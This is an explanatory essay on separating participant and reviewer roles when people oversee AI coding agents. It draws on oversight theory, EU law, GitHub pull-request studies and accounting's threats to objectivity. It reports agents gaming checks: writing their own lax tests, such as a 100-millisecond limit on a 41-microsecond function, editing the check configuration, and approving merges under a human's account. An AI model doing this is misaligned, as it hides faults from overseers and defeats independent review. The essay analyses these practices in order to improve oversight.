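# Taking part in automated work and reviewing it: how to separate human oversight roles

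## The people around an automated pipeline and the roles they hold

Human oversight of automated work means having people watch what a machine does, check its results, and stop or change it where necessary. In software companies and research groups, the machine is now often an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a command line. The people who direct agents often also approve what the agents produce, so they both take part in the work and review it. Auditors, airlines, hospitals and banks had to deal with this combination long before AI.

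Suppose an engineer wants her company's customers to be able to reset their passwords by text message. She writes the task in a few sentences and hands it to an agent, which reads the company's code, edits several files and runs the tests. She corrects it twice while it works, once because it has begun to build a new messaging service when the company already has one, and once because its reset codes never expire. Now and then the agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, such as running a command that installs outside software. She approves each one. When the agent has finished, she reads the proposed change and approves that too, and customers are using the new reset option by the afternoon.

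A software team keeps its code in one shared store. A programmer or an agent works on a copy, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the shared code. In review, somebody reads the proposal and approves it, asks for changes or refuses it. Merging puts the approved change into the shared code, from which the company builds its product. The whole sequence, from the written task to the change that customers use, is an automated pipeline, meaning a series of steps, most of them done by agents, that produces something people rely on.

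The engineer is a participant in this pipeline because she set, steered, corrected and approved steps of the work while the agent was doing it. Her last approval is therefore a self-review of work she had directed. An independent reviewer would be someone who took no part in producing the work and does not answer to those who did. The story has no such person, although a log of the day would show human approval at every point where the company might want it.

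### Gates and switches

People in the field would say that the engineer was "in the loop", but the phrase is loose. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that it covers both a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting human roles by cause, according to whether the process would have produced its result without the person.

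Baum and Laux define a human as *in the loop* of a process if no run of the process can produce an output without that human's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces outputs by default, but the human could prevent, modify or override the output. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They call the gate's role constitutive, since it is part of what makes the decision, and the switch's role corrective.

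The engineer was both a gate and a switch. The agent could not start until she gave it a task, and it stopped at each permission prompt until she answered, so at those points she was a gate. She acted as a switch when she made her two corrections, since the agent would have continued without them and delivered a feature with a redundant messaging service and reset codes that never expire. The same half-hour of reading before final approval could make her either one, depending on the company's settings. She is a gate if the software blocks every merge until she approves, and a switch if changes merge automatically once the tests pass and she can only step in to prevent it.

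So the labels depend on which process one means, and Baum and Laux accept this. Their example is a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either, though a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity has some influence in advance.

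That last kind of influence belongs to a further division, by timing, within the on-the-loop role:

- *Synchronous* correction happens while the process runs. The engineer watches the agent edit files and interrupts it.
- *Asynchronous* correction comes later and changes what the system does next time. She reads the agent's logs on Friday and rewrites its standing instructions.
- *Anticipatory* correction sets limits beforehand. She draws up a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, and revises the list when she sees how the agent uses it.

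Baum and Laux count advance limits as correction only if the system is already deployed, the limits concern a particular use of it, and the person can revise them in light of experience. They add these conditions because every designer constrains what a system will later do, and they do not want to call every designer an overseer.

Each synchronous correction may well improve the work, but it also leaves a little less of it that the person making the correction can later judge as an outsider. A person on the loop is not necessary for the process in general, but once she intervenes, she becomes necessary for that particular output. The reset codes in the engineer's pull request expire because she said they should, so when she later reads that part of the code, she is reading her own decision.

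Laux had already drawn the contrast between constitutive and corrective roles in 2023, in work that Baum and Laux cite, under the terms first-degree and second-degree oversight. A doctor who chooses a treatment with the help of a program's prediction was a first-degree overseer, because the doctor's judgement goes into the original decision. An auditor who checks the hospital's system afterwards was a second-degree overseer, who could correct a decision but not help make it. Laux counted both roles as oversight, but in the 2026 paper the word has a narrower meaning.

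### Who counts as an overseer

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a process and intervene if necessary, who is in a position to do so, and whose purpose is to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, meaning that the overseer can step in but need not be involved in each decision, and the process can run without the overseer.

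Under this definition, clicking "approve" does not by itself make someone an overseer, even if the process cannot continue without the click, because the person may add no judgement. The definition also sets a standard for people on the loop. Someone with a dashboard and a stop button is in the right position to oversee, but does not meet the standard if they have had no training or have six other dashboards to watch.

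One person can hold both roles, which Baum and Laux call *role duality*. They still regard the roles as distinct, much as a company's treasurer and its largest shareholder are distinct positions even if one person holds both. The practical problem they see is that someone who must act for the process to function is in effect a component of it, and then has to stand back and judge the process as a whole. Taking part helps by making a person engaged and familiar with the work, but it may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. They list role conflict, conflict of interest and automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking) among the dangers.

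The overlap between these roles is a design problem because organisations often cannot simply forbid it. Sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person who already runs the process, and a second one is impractical. Baum and Laux want organisations to plan for the overlap by adding an independent overseer at another level or building in checks that expose disagreement, though they say neither measure removes the tension. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. It establishes that the roles differ and gives reasons to expect trouble when they merge, but how much trouble is an empirical question.

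### Two tests in European law

European law draws a similar distinction between two tests for human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention.

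On that wording, the test is whether a person was involved. A bank employee who confirms every loan refusal without reading the file would seem to satisfy it, and Baum and Laux think the article insufficient for that reason. European data protection authorities have been stricter than the wording, holding since 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The Court of Justice of the EU has also ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that Baum and Laux cite, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A case can therefore still fall under the article when an employee is involved later in the process.

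*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets a different test. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Having someone present is not enough to meet this test. Baum and Laux read the article as requiring a working means of intervention, and argue that this may protect people better than an approval step that lets every case through.

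One paragraph of Article 14 fits Baum and Laux's reading less well. When a remote biometric identification system reports a match, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those two people are gates in Baum and Laux's terms, and the legislators evidently thought gates could be useful if two people had to confirm the match separately.

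Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. One stated reason for the amendment was the delay in writing technical standards. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

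Article 22 of the GDPR still applies as written, but the EU is considering changes to it. The European Commission proposed restructuring it. An early draft from the Council, where the member states sit, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the Council agreed its position for the coming negotiations.

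Neither article would normally apply to the engineer's password feature, because a pull request is not a decision about a person, and writing code for a login page does not by itself make an agent a high-risk system. Applying their tests to her is still useful. She more than meets the GDPR's test. Whether she meets the AI Act's depends on facts that would not be in the log, such as how well she understood the code and how long she looked at it. She could meet both while reviewing her own work, since neither article requires the person who oversees a system to have taken no part in what it did.

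### Being a gate and being independent

Suppose the company adds a rule that a member of its security team must approve any change to login code before it merges. The security reviewer did not write the task or watch the agent, and he reports to a different manager. He is a gate because the change cannot merge without his approval. Under Baum and Laux's definition, he is not an overseer in that capacity, which is odd because he is the only person in the company who comes to the change from outside.

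The oddity mostly goes away if one separates making the change from releasing it. The security reviewer takes no part in making the change and is a gate only for its release. But the example shows that whether someone is a gate or a switch can't be inferred from whether they are independent, or vice versa. The first depends on what happens if they do nothing, and the second on what they did earlier and whom they answer to.

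The engineer at her screen is in the opposite position from the security reviewer. She can halt the agent at any moment, but that power doesn't make her independent of the work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The engineer does well on these conditions, since she can stop the agent and, having written the task, probably knows more about it than anybody else. Only the condition about intentions touches on her wish to see the feature finished. Independence is rightly not one of the four, because a participant can oversee effectively without it, while a security reviewer who has it is still ineffective if she lacks the time to understand the change or the company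 ignores her objections.

Crossing the two properties gives four positions, all of which can exist in the same company:

| | Took part in the work | Took no part and does not answer to those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: the process cannot finish without this person | The engineer must approve her own agent's pull request before it can merge | A member of the security team must approve any change to login code before it can merge |
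| Switch: the process runs by default, but this person can stop or change it | The engineer watches the agent edit files and interrupts it when she sees a mistake | An internal auditor reads a sample of merged changes each week and can suspend the agent or tighten its permissions |

An organisation that says it has "a human in the loop" tells you that somebody is in the top row, but not which column they are in.

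The columns also divide people less clearly than the rows do. A junior colleague who has never seen the change but reports to the engineer belongs in neither column. The security reviewer can move from the right column to the left. If he dislikes how the code generates reset codes and rewrites that part himself, he is a participant the next time the pull request comes up for review.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for dividing software security work between people and AI models, Ghanem (2026) treats independence as a property of a pair, the checker and the producer, so the same checker may be independent of one producer and not of another. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. The security reviewer may have all three kinds of independence from the engineer, but if he begins by reading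 the agent's explanation of why the change is safe, he gives up some of his independence from the agent.

Baum and Laux describe a slower version of the same process. In their example, a clinician oversees a system that warns when intensive care patients are deteriorating. She can override it at any time, but after long use she has learned to assess danger the way the system does, and she still does so when she overrules an alert. Her judgement is therefore partly inside the process, even though she is causally outside it.

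### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

A company that wants to assign these positions needs names for jobs as well as for causal roles. Ghanem distinguishes three jobs, which differ in authority, timescale and what the person has to know.

The *operator* performs or approves individual actions, as the engineer does at each permission prompt. An operator needs competence at the task, the relevant information on the screen and enough time to decide. Ghanem says bluntly that operators who lack these things should not be counted as oversight.

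The *supervisor* works on the loop, setting an "envelope", a range of actions with limited and reversible consequences that the machine may take without approval for each one. The supervisor then monitors what the machine does, vetoes or halts actions, and audits a sample afterwards. The supervisor needs an overview of the whole pipeline more than detailed knowledge of each item. Whoever wrote the list of commands that the engineer's agent may run without asking was acting as a supervisor, and in a small team that was probably the engineer.

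The *accountable owner* decides what the system should do and which actions may go ahead without approval. This person accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome, even when no human intervened. Ghanem requires the owner to be organisationally independent of the team that builds or operates the models. On this account, the owner's authority has to lie with a person because every automated check compares the work with a stated requirement and cannot show whether that requirement was right. If the engineer's task had not mentioned expiry and she had not noticed the omission, tests written from that task could still have passed.

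Ghanem holds that operators with the competence, information and time can provide "oversight", whether or not they act as a gate, while Baum and Laux use the word only for people on the loop. This difference matters little in practice, since neither would count a hurried approval as a safeguard. A more important limit of Ghanem's job titles is that "operator" covers both the engineer who approves her own agent's pull request and the security reviewer who approves it from outside. Ghanem addresses that case separately, saying that an independent person should review generated code that touches authentication, including any password reset, and finish the review before seeing the agent's reasons.

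Under that scheme, the engineer still answers permission prompts and makes corrections, but the security reviewer now makes the final decision on the merge. Neither of them is the accountable owner. That might be a director outside the engineering team who decided that login changes need outside approval and who will have to answer to customers if the reset codes leak.

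## Finding where the same person does the work and checks it

The company in the password example now requires a security reviewer to approve changes to login code, so its records show two people instead of one. To find out whether their roles are really separate, someone has to go through the pipeline and write down who made each decision, because an organisation chart does not show who did what on a given piece of work.

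### Mapping one change

It is best to begin with one recent change that reached customers. A written procedure describes what people ought to do, and many overlaps come from what they did instead. Six decisions are enough for most coding pipelines: what the task is, how the agent will carry it out, which tests the result must pass, which commands the agent may run, whether the change merges, and when customers get it. For each decision, the person drawing the map writes down:

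1. who shaped it, which includes anyone who wrote, corrected or approved an earlier version, and any agent together with the person who instructed it
2. who checks it, meaning who looks at it with the power to refuse it
3. whom the checker answers to, meaning who sets the checker's deadlines and judges their performance.

A row gets a mark if the checker also helped to shape the decision, if the checker answers to someone who did, or if nobody checks it at all. One more question then goes to every checker: what do you compare the work with, and who wrote that? For the password feature, the map might look like this:

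| Decision | Who shaped it | Who checks it | Whom the checker answers to | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: add password reset by text message | Engineer; security reviewer, through his written standard for reset codes | Nobody | | No check |
| Plan: which files to change and which messaging service to use | Agent; engineer, who corrected it | Engineer | Engineering manager | Engineer judges a plan she corrected |
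| Tests: what the feature must do to pass | Agent, working from the task and the standard | Engineer, who looks at whether they pass | Engineering manager | Agent wrote both the code and its tests |
| Commands: what the agent may run | Agent; engineer, who listed the commands that need no approval | Engineer, at permission prompts | Engineering manager | Engineer applies her own list |
| Merge: whether the change enters the shared code | Agent; engineer | Security reviewer | Head of security | Reviewer compares the change with his own standard |
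| Release: when customers get the feature | Engineer | Junior colleague, who watches for errors and can withdraw the feature | Engineer | Checker answers to the engineer |

Every row has a mark, which is common when a small team draws its first map. A mark only records an overlap, and some overlaps are sensible. For instance, the engineer is the obvious person to answer permission prompts because she knows what the agent is trying to do.

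### When the checker wrote the standard

The security reviewer influenced the change he is checking, because last year he wrote the company's standard for reset codes, which the engineer attached to the task. The standard requires six random digits, sent only to a phone number that the customer has confirmed, but it sets no limit on wrong guesses. Most companies would still leave the merge row unmarked, since the reviewer didn't work on the change directly.

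The agent built what the standard requires, and the engineer made the codes expire after an hour. The reviewer compares the change with his standard, finds that it meets every requirement and approves it. But the codes have six digits, so there are only a million of them, and a script that makes 300 guesses a second can try them all in 56 minutes, before a code expires.

The reviewer is still well placed to judge whether the code meets the standard, but not whether the standard is complete, since he already decided that when he wrote it. The map should list the two questions in separate rows and name someone else for the one about completeness.

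The same problem arises when the agent writes the tests. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. They rebuilt 30 that had merged and ran each one's own tests on the original code. The tests would run on that code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17. Tests of ordinary behaviour should pass on both versions, because a faster program should give the same answers as before. Passing them was therefore no evidence of a speed-up, and nine of the 30 changes brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

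Even a speed test may check very little. In one pull request that Qi and colleagues describe, Copilot added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. An engineer who approves the change because the tests pass is relying on the agent's own definition of success.

An agent can also edit the files that configure the automatic checks. If it does and the change merges without formal review, a pass gives no independent assurance, because the agent changed the check that its own work had to pass. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that pull requests changing an application and its deployment set-up together were less likely to get human review when an agent made them. Even among outside contributors without special rights in a project,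 the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' changes. The tests row should therefore name whoever can edit the checks as well as whoever wrote them.

### How common the overlap is on public GitHub

Researchers cannot draw the whole map from public data, but they can fill in parts of the merge row for tens of thousands of pull requests on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Many researchers use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, mostly from 2025.

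*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev with 6,618 human ones. Among those that were merged, the submitter also did the merging for 77.51% of the agent pull requests and 57.63% of the human ones. On these figures, merging one's own work was already normal on public GitHub, and agents appeared to make it more common.

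*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, found no recorded review for 28.92% of agent pull requests and 34.52% of human ones in popular repositories that had both. AI systems wrote many of the reviews, so the share with some visible human participation is more useful here. It was almost the same for both kinds of pull request, at about 30% and 31%. Across all the popular repositories in the collection, 61.38% of agent pull requests had no recorded review, but for many of those repositories the collection has no human pull requests to compare.

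The comments people wrote in those reviews did differ. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into instructions to an AI agent, messages to other automated tools, and everything else, which they called human review. Instructions to agents made up 25.92% of human comments on agent pull requests and 1.63% on human pull requests. Human review made up 65.53% of human comments on agent pull requests and 93.56% on human pull requests.

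Part of that gap comes from the sorting rule. "Please fix the null check" counts as human review when a reviewer writes it to a colleague, but as steering when the reviewer writes it to Devin, a coding agent. The human review category also includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much evaluation reviewers did. The comparison is still useful for a role map, because a reviewer who steers the agent and then approves the next version belongs in both columns.

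In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined who took part in each review, using the full pull request histories of 2,860 public repositories. They averaged the results by project so that the largest projects would not dominate, and counted the person who invoked an agent as the author of its pull request. The author was the only human in the review for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones.

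The result depends on who counts as the author of an agent's pull request. If it is the person who invoked the agent, Agarwal and colleagues' categories, added together, show that somebody besides the author took part in reviewing 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the person who invoked it counts as a separate reviewer, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible, but the lower figure is the right one for finding overlaps, because whoever sets an agent's task has taken part in the work.

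They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. Reviews by the author alone became only modestly less common, so most of the improvement came from people starting to read the work of agents they had invoked themselves.

### Whose account opened the pull request

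Qi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of Yoshioka and colleagues' result. They studied every pull request opened between January and June 2025 in five repositories that both agents and people used heavily. After removing bots and mislabelled cases, they had 1,059 pull requests by agents and 953 by humans. Among pull requests that no third party had approved, 12% of the agents' merged, against 61% of the humans'. Authors did the merging for 88% of the human pull requests that merged without approval. At Airbyte, a data-transfer software company, authors merged 136 of the 145 human pull requests that nobody else had approved, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent pull requests merged.

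Agents' work thus looks more exposed to self-approval than people's in one study and much less exposed in the other. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the tools' accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under their operator's account, while Copilot, Devin and Jules have their own bot accounts. In Qi and colleagues' main sample of performance fixes, operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of merged cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. For the three tools with bot accounts, someone else merged the work in every case where GitHub recorded who merged it.

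The rate of self-merging can therefore vary widely with the mix of tools in a sample. Codex produced 21,799 (65%) of the 33,596 agent pull requests in Yoshioka and colleagues' sample, so a high rate was to be expected. Almost all the agent pull requests in the five repositories came from Devin, whose bot account leaves the merge to someone else. Qi and colleagues' main sample is more mixed, and their counts imply that operators merged their own agent's work in 306 of 625 merged cases (49%). The samples also differ in their projects and kinds of task, so tool mix may not explain the whole difference. Still, neither 77.51% nor 12% can be taken as a general rate of self-review for agents' work.

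Operators merged 306 changes themselves, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no human comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio in web pages, merged a 19-line Codex change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not repeat a calculation. The new code checked a stored value but never saved one, so the program kept repeating the calculation for decoded audio.

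A bot account can also hide an overlap. Qi and colleagues show a pull request that Devin opened at Cal.com, a scheduling company. Its description identifies the person who requested the work by an email address that appears to belong to one of the maintainers. That maintainer suggested a stricter limit for one of the tests and later merged the change, which a second maintainer had approved. GitHub's record lists the bot as the author and the first maintainer as the person who merged the work, although he had apparently commissioned it and helped to shape its tests. Even without the second maintainer's approval, the record would have shown separate accounts for writing the change and merging it.

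Accounts also affect who appears to have started the work. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, classified 29,585 pull requests by who began them and who merged them. They inferred who began each one from the type and name of the account behind the first recorded commit (a saved set of changes). By this measure, agents began at least 96% of pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while humans began at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. They interpret this as a difference in who takes the initiative, but it may partly reflect whose name is on the first commit. Their method classifies Cursor as agent-led, although Qi and colleagues found that its pull requests come from the operator's account.

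Chung and Hassan also found that people did nearly all the merging. Agents authorised fewer than 0.1% of merges for Cursor, Devin and Copilot. But when an automated account carries out a merge, the log records that account, not whoever decided to merge. A person may have read the change and told the software to merge it, or may have had no part in the decision.

Names on commits are no more reliable as evidence. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) labels agent pull requests by whether those names match known bots. In about two thirds of the pull requests, at least one author and one committer did not match, and 80.6% of these merged, compared with 41.3% of those where all the names matched. The paper warns against taking the labels as evidence that human involvement doubles the chance of success, because nobody has checked them by hand, some agents use human-looking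 names, and the data don't record how much work a person did.

The human groups in these comparisons also contain errors. Duma and colleagues found that bots or AI agents had produced 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human, and removed them. Yoshioka and colleagues report the full 6,618 as their human group, so about a sixth of it may be mislabelled. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers their figure of 57.63%. The problem may be larger outside AIDev. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers the code that sets up servers and networks, counts 27,842 "silent" agent pull requests, which did not disclose the agent, and 10,779 that did.

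### What GitHub does not record

A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because they could not distinguish them from merges that nobody had read. Studies can also make the opposite error and count an unreviewed change as reviewed. In one of the five repositories that Qi and colleagues studied, a maintainer's account commented on 220 of 283 agent pull requests to say that AI agents had written the review. On 162 of them, this was the only comment from anyone but the author. These comments count towards the finding that a third party reviewed or commented on 89% of agent pull requests across the five repositories.

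These counts also don't show whether self-review lets more mistakes through. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether merged pull requests needed repair within 30 days. They confirmed a repair for 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents. In 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work, the agent that made the original change also opened the repair. However, the study did not compare self-reviewed work with work that someone else reviewed.

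Most of the role map is missing from the public record. GitHub rarely shows who thought of the task, who corrected the plan while the agent was working, or whom the reviewer answers to. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers rarely know how each line came to exist, and infer it from descriptions, tests and the way the contributor answers questions. The studies also cover public projects, where a lone developer may have nobody else to check the work. A company with several engineers and an auditor might separate the roles better, or it might only keep tidier records of the same practice.

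*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one such company, Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. Its engineering team of three was preparing for a security audit. From 3 October 2026, the company's main code repository accepted a change only after an account other than the author's approved it. Manji checked GitHub's records covering the next two weeks, leaving out routine updates by a bot, and found that all 263 merges had the required approval.

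Manji also had saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which outside researchers lack. The transcripts showed that for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried an agent's marker. GitHub displayed these as one colleague approving another's work. Manji had made some of the approval decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

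The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but that doesn't show that a person reviewed the code without AI help either. One of the two engineers reported using AI agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checking the agents' findings before posting. The same engineer rated their ability to tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request at 2 out of 5.

Manji noted which source could establish each step of a change. GitHub recorded which account approved and merged it, and the transcripts showed whether an agent had issued the command. Neither source established who had decided to accept the change. A company can do the same in its own role map by adding a column that records whether each name comes from a platform record, a transcript or somebody's memory. It should also ask people while they still remember, because the "who checks it" entry for Bashi AI's 71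 merges can now only be "unknown".

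## How taking part affects a reviewer's judgement

An overlap on the role map can improve checking as well as weaken it. The engineer in the password example knows what she wanted, while a stranger has to infer it from a few sentences and the code. She also noticed the second messaging service when the agent had only begun to build it, and she stopped it with one message. The security reviewer would have first seen that service in a finished pull request, and he might not have known that the company already had a messaging service.

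Taking part also keeps the reviewer in practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who only watch a machine become worse at checking it. It describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched for faults and stepped in when needed. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in very few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. That skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Operators also tend to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

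Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them. Software companies may now be in a similar position, since many people who review agents' code learned to judge code by writing it.

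Some of this applies poorly to code review. Reviewers can take time to think about a pull request, so fast reactions matter only in emergencies such as an outage. Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies better, as does another of her ironies. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An engineer whose agent writes code faster than she can read it has the same problem.

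These are reasons for reviewers to do some of the work, though not necessarily the work they review. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The security reviewer could likewise keep his skills by building other features. Only two of the engineer's advantages, knowing the intent and seeing errors early, depend on taking part in this particular change. She can write down much of the intent for someone else, and she can still catch errors early if another person makes the final decision.

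### Five threats from accounting

Accountants have long had to decide when a person is too close to some work to judge it. *The Conceptual Framework* (2025), a section of the profession's international code of ethics by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sorts the dangers into five kinds of "threat". A threat is a circumstance that might distort someone's judgement, so identifying one does not imply wrongdoing. Accountants decide whether a threat is acceptable by asking what a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude from the same facts.

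The code does not bind software engineers, but its categories depend more on people's interests and relationships than on accounting. Peres Jorge (2026), a director at IESBA, argued in a May presentation that the code suits a time when AI runs core business processes, because it states principles that do not depend on any technology.

*Self-interest* is the threat that a financial or other interest will influence someone's judgement. Suppose the engineer's manager judges her on how many features she delivers each quarter. If she rejects her agent's change on the last day of the quarter, she delivers one fewer feature, and the customers who benefit from her caution will never know about it. Adding a second person does not always help. *Objectivity of an engagement quality reviewer* (2025), guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the example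 of two audit partners who review each other's audits. Two engineers who approve each other's agents' pull requests are in the same position. A role map would show a different name in each column, but each engineer has a reason to be lenient with the other.

*Self-review* is the threat that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or earlier work that a present judgement relies on. When the engineer reads the code behind her one-hour expiry, she is likely to check that the timer works and less likely to ask whether an hour is too long. The hour gave the guessing script time to try every code, whereas ten minutes would have let it try only 18% of them.

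IESBA's definition also covers earlier work by other people in the same firm, if the accountant relies on it. Under that definition, a reviewer can face a self-review threat without having worked on what he reviews. If the security reviewer bases his approval on a colleague's earlier conclusion that the messaging service is safe, he may not examine that conclusion properly.

*Advocacy* means promoting a client's or employer's position to the point of losing objectivity. ICAEW's guidance gives examples of how the other four threats arise for reviewers of audits, but none for advocacy. The threat may be fairly common in agent work, because the person who persuaded a company to adopt coding agents is often the person who knows enough to judge their output. Each change she rejects weakens the case she made to her directors.

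An advocate can also bias the evidence by how she questions an AI system. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from a committee of British and Irish accountancy bodies, treats the framing of prompts as a matter of objectivity. An engineer who asks an agent to explain why the reset feature is secure is asking for arguments in its favour, and she would learn more by asking the agent to try to break into an account.

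The *familiarity* threat arises when a long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic to another party or too accepting of their work. IESBA has clients and employers in mind, but a reviewer who has worked beside the engineer for six years is in much the same position. A reviewer can also grow used to the agent. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and a reviewer may likewise check an agent's pull request less effectively after 200 good ones.

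*Intimidation* is actual or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively. ICAEW's example is a reviewer who reports directly to the partner responsible for the audit. On the role map, the junior colleague who can withdraw the password feature reports to the engineer who released it, so to withdraw it she would have to tell her boss that releasing it was a mistake.

Managers can also put pressure on reviewers through the way they judge caution after the event. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier experiment in which evaluators rated audit staff who had shown an appropriate level of scepticism. The evaluators rewarded staff who found a misstatement and penalised those who found nothing. An attempt to reduce this effect failed.

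A security reviewer who holds up a login change for two days and then finds nothing wrong with it could expect similar treatment, even if the delay was reasonable given what he knew. The experiment studied the people who evaluate sceptics, so it doesn't show how much less carefully reviewers check as a result. But it identifies a pressure that remains after a company moves the reviewer to a different manager.

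One arrangement can create several threats to a reviewer's judgement, and removing one may leave the rest. If the engineer's manager stopped counting features, the engineer would have less to lose by rejecting the change, but she would still be judging a timer whose purpose she had set.

### Commitment to an earlier choice

Someone with nothing to gain or fear can still misjudge work she helped to produce. Researchers have studied one such error, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*, mostly through investment decisions. In *Economics and Business Review* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers describe the classic experiment, which Staw published in 1976. Some participants read about a company with falling income and chose which of two product lines should get extra development money. Others read that somebody else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results and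 divided a further $20 million between the two lines. When the chosen line had done badly, people gave it far more money if they had chosen it themselves.

*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) used a similar case to find out where the judgement goes wrong. In one experiment, 204 students learned that a company division was failing after receiving an investment that only some of them had chosen. They could then read up to six of twelve expert reports, half for investing more and half against. Both groups picked roughly equal numbers of each, but the students who had made the first decision put an average of €10.00 million out of a possible €20 million into the division, compared with €8.56 million for the others.

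In another experiment, Schultze and colleagues had 164 students each choose four out of eight reports to read and rate them from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's competence. They compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had read the same reports with no decision to make. If the neutral readers gave two reports 7 each, and a student gave 7.4 to the one in favour of investing and 6.6 to the one against, both ratings would lean towards investing by 0.4, so the student's bias score would be 0.4. Students who had made the first decision had an average bias score of 0.4, while the others averaged −0.01.

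The difference is modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it explained part of the extra investment. Schultze and colleagues point to a likely mechanism from earlier research, in which information that contradicts people's opinions catches their attention, so they examine it harder and find more faults in it. An engineer checking her own agent's change might therefore run the same security scans as an outsider and read all the results, but dismiss a warning as a false alarm more quickly.

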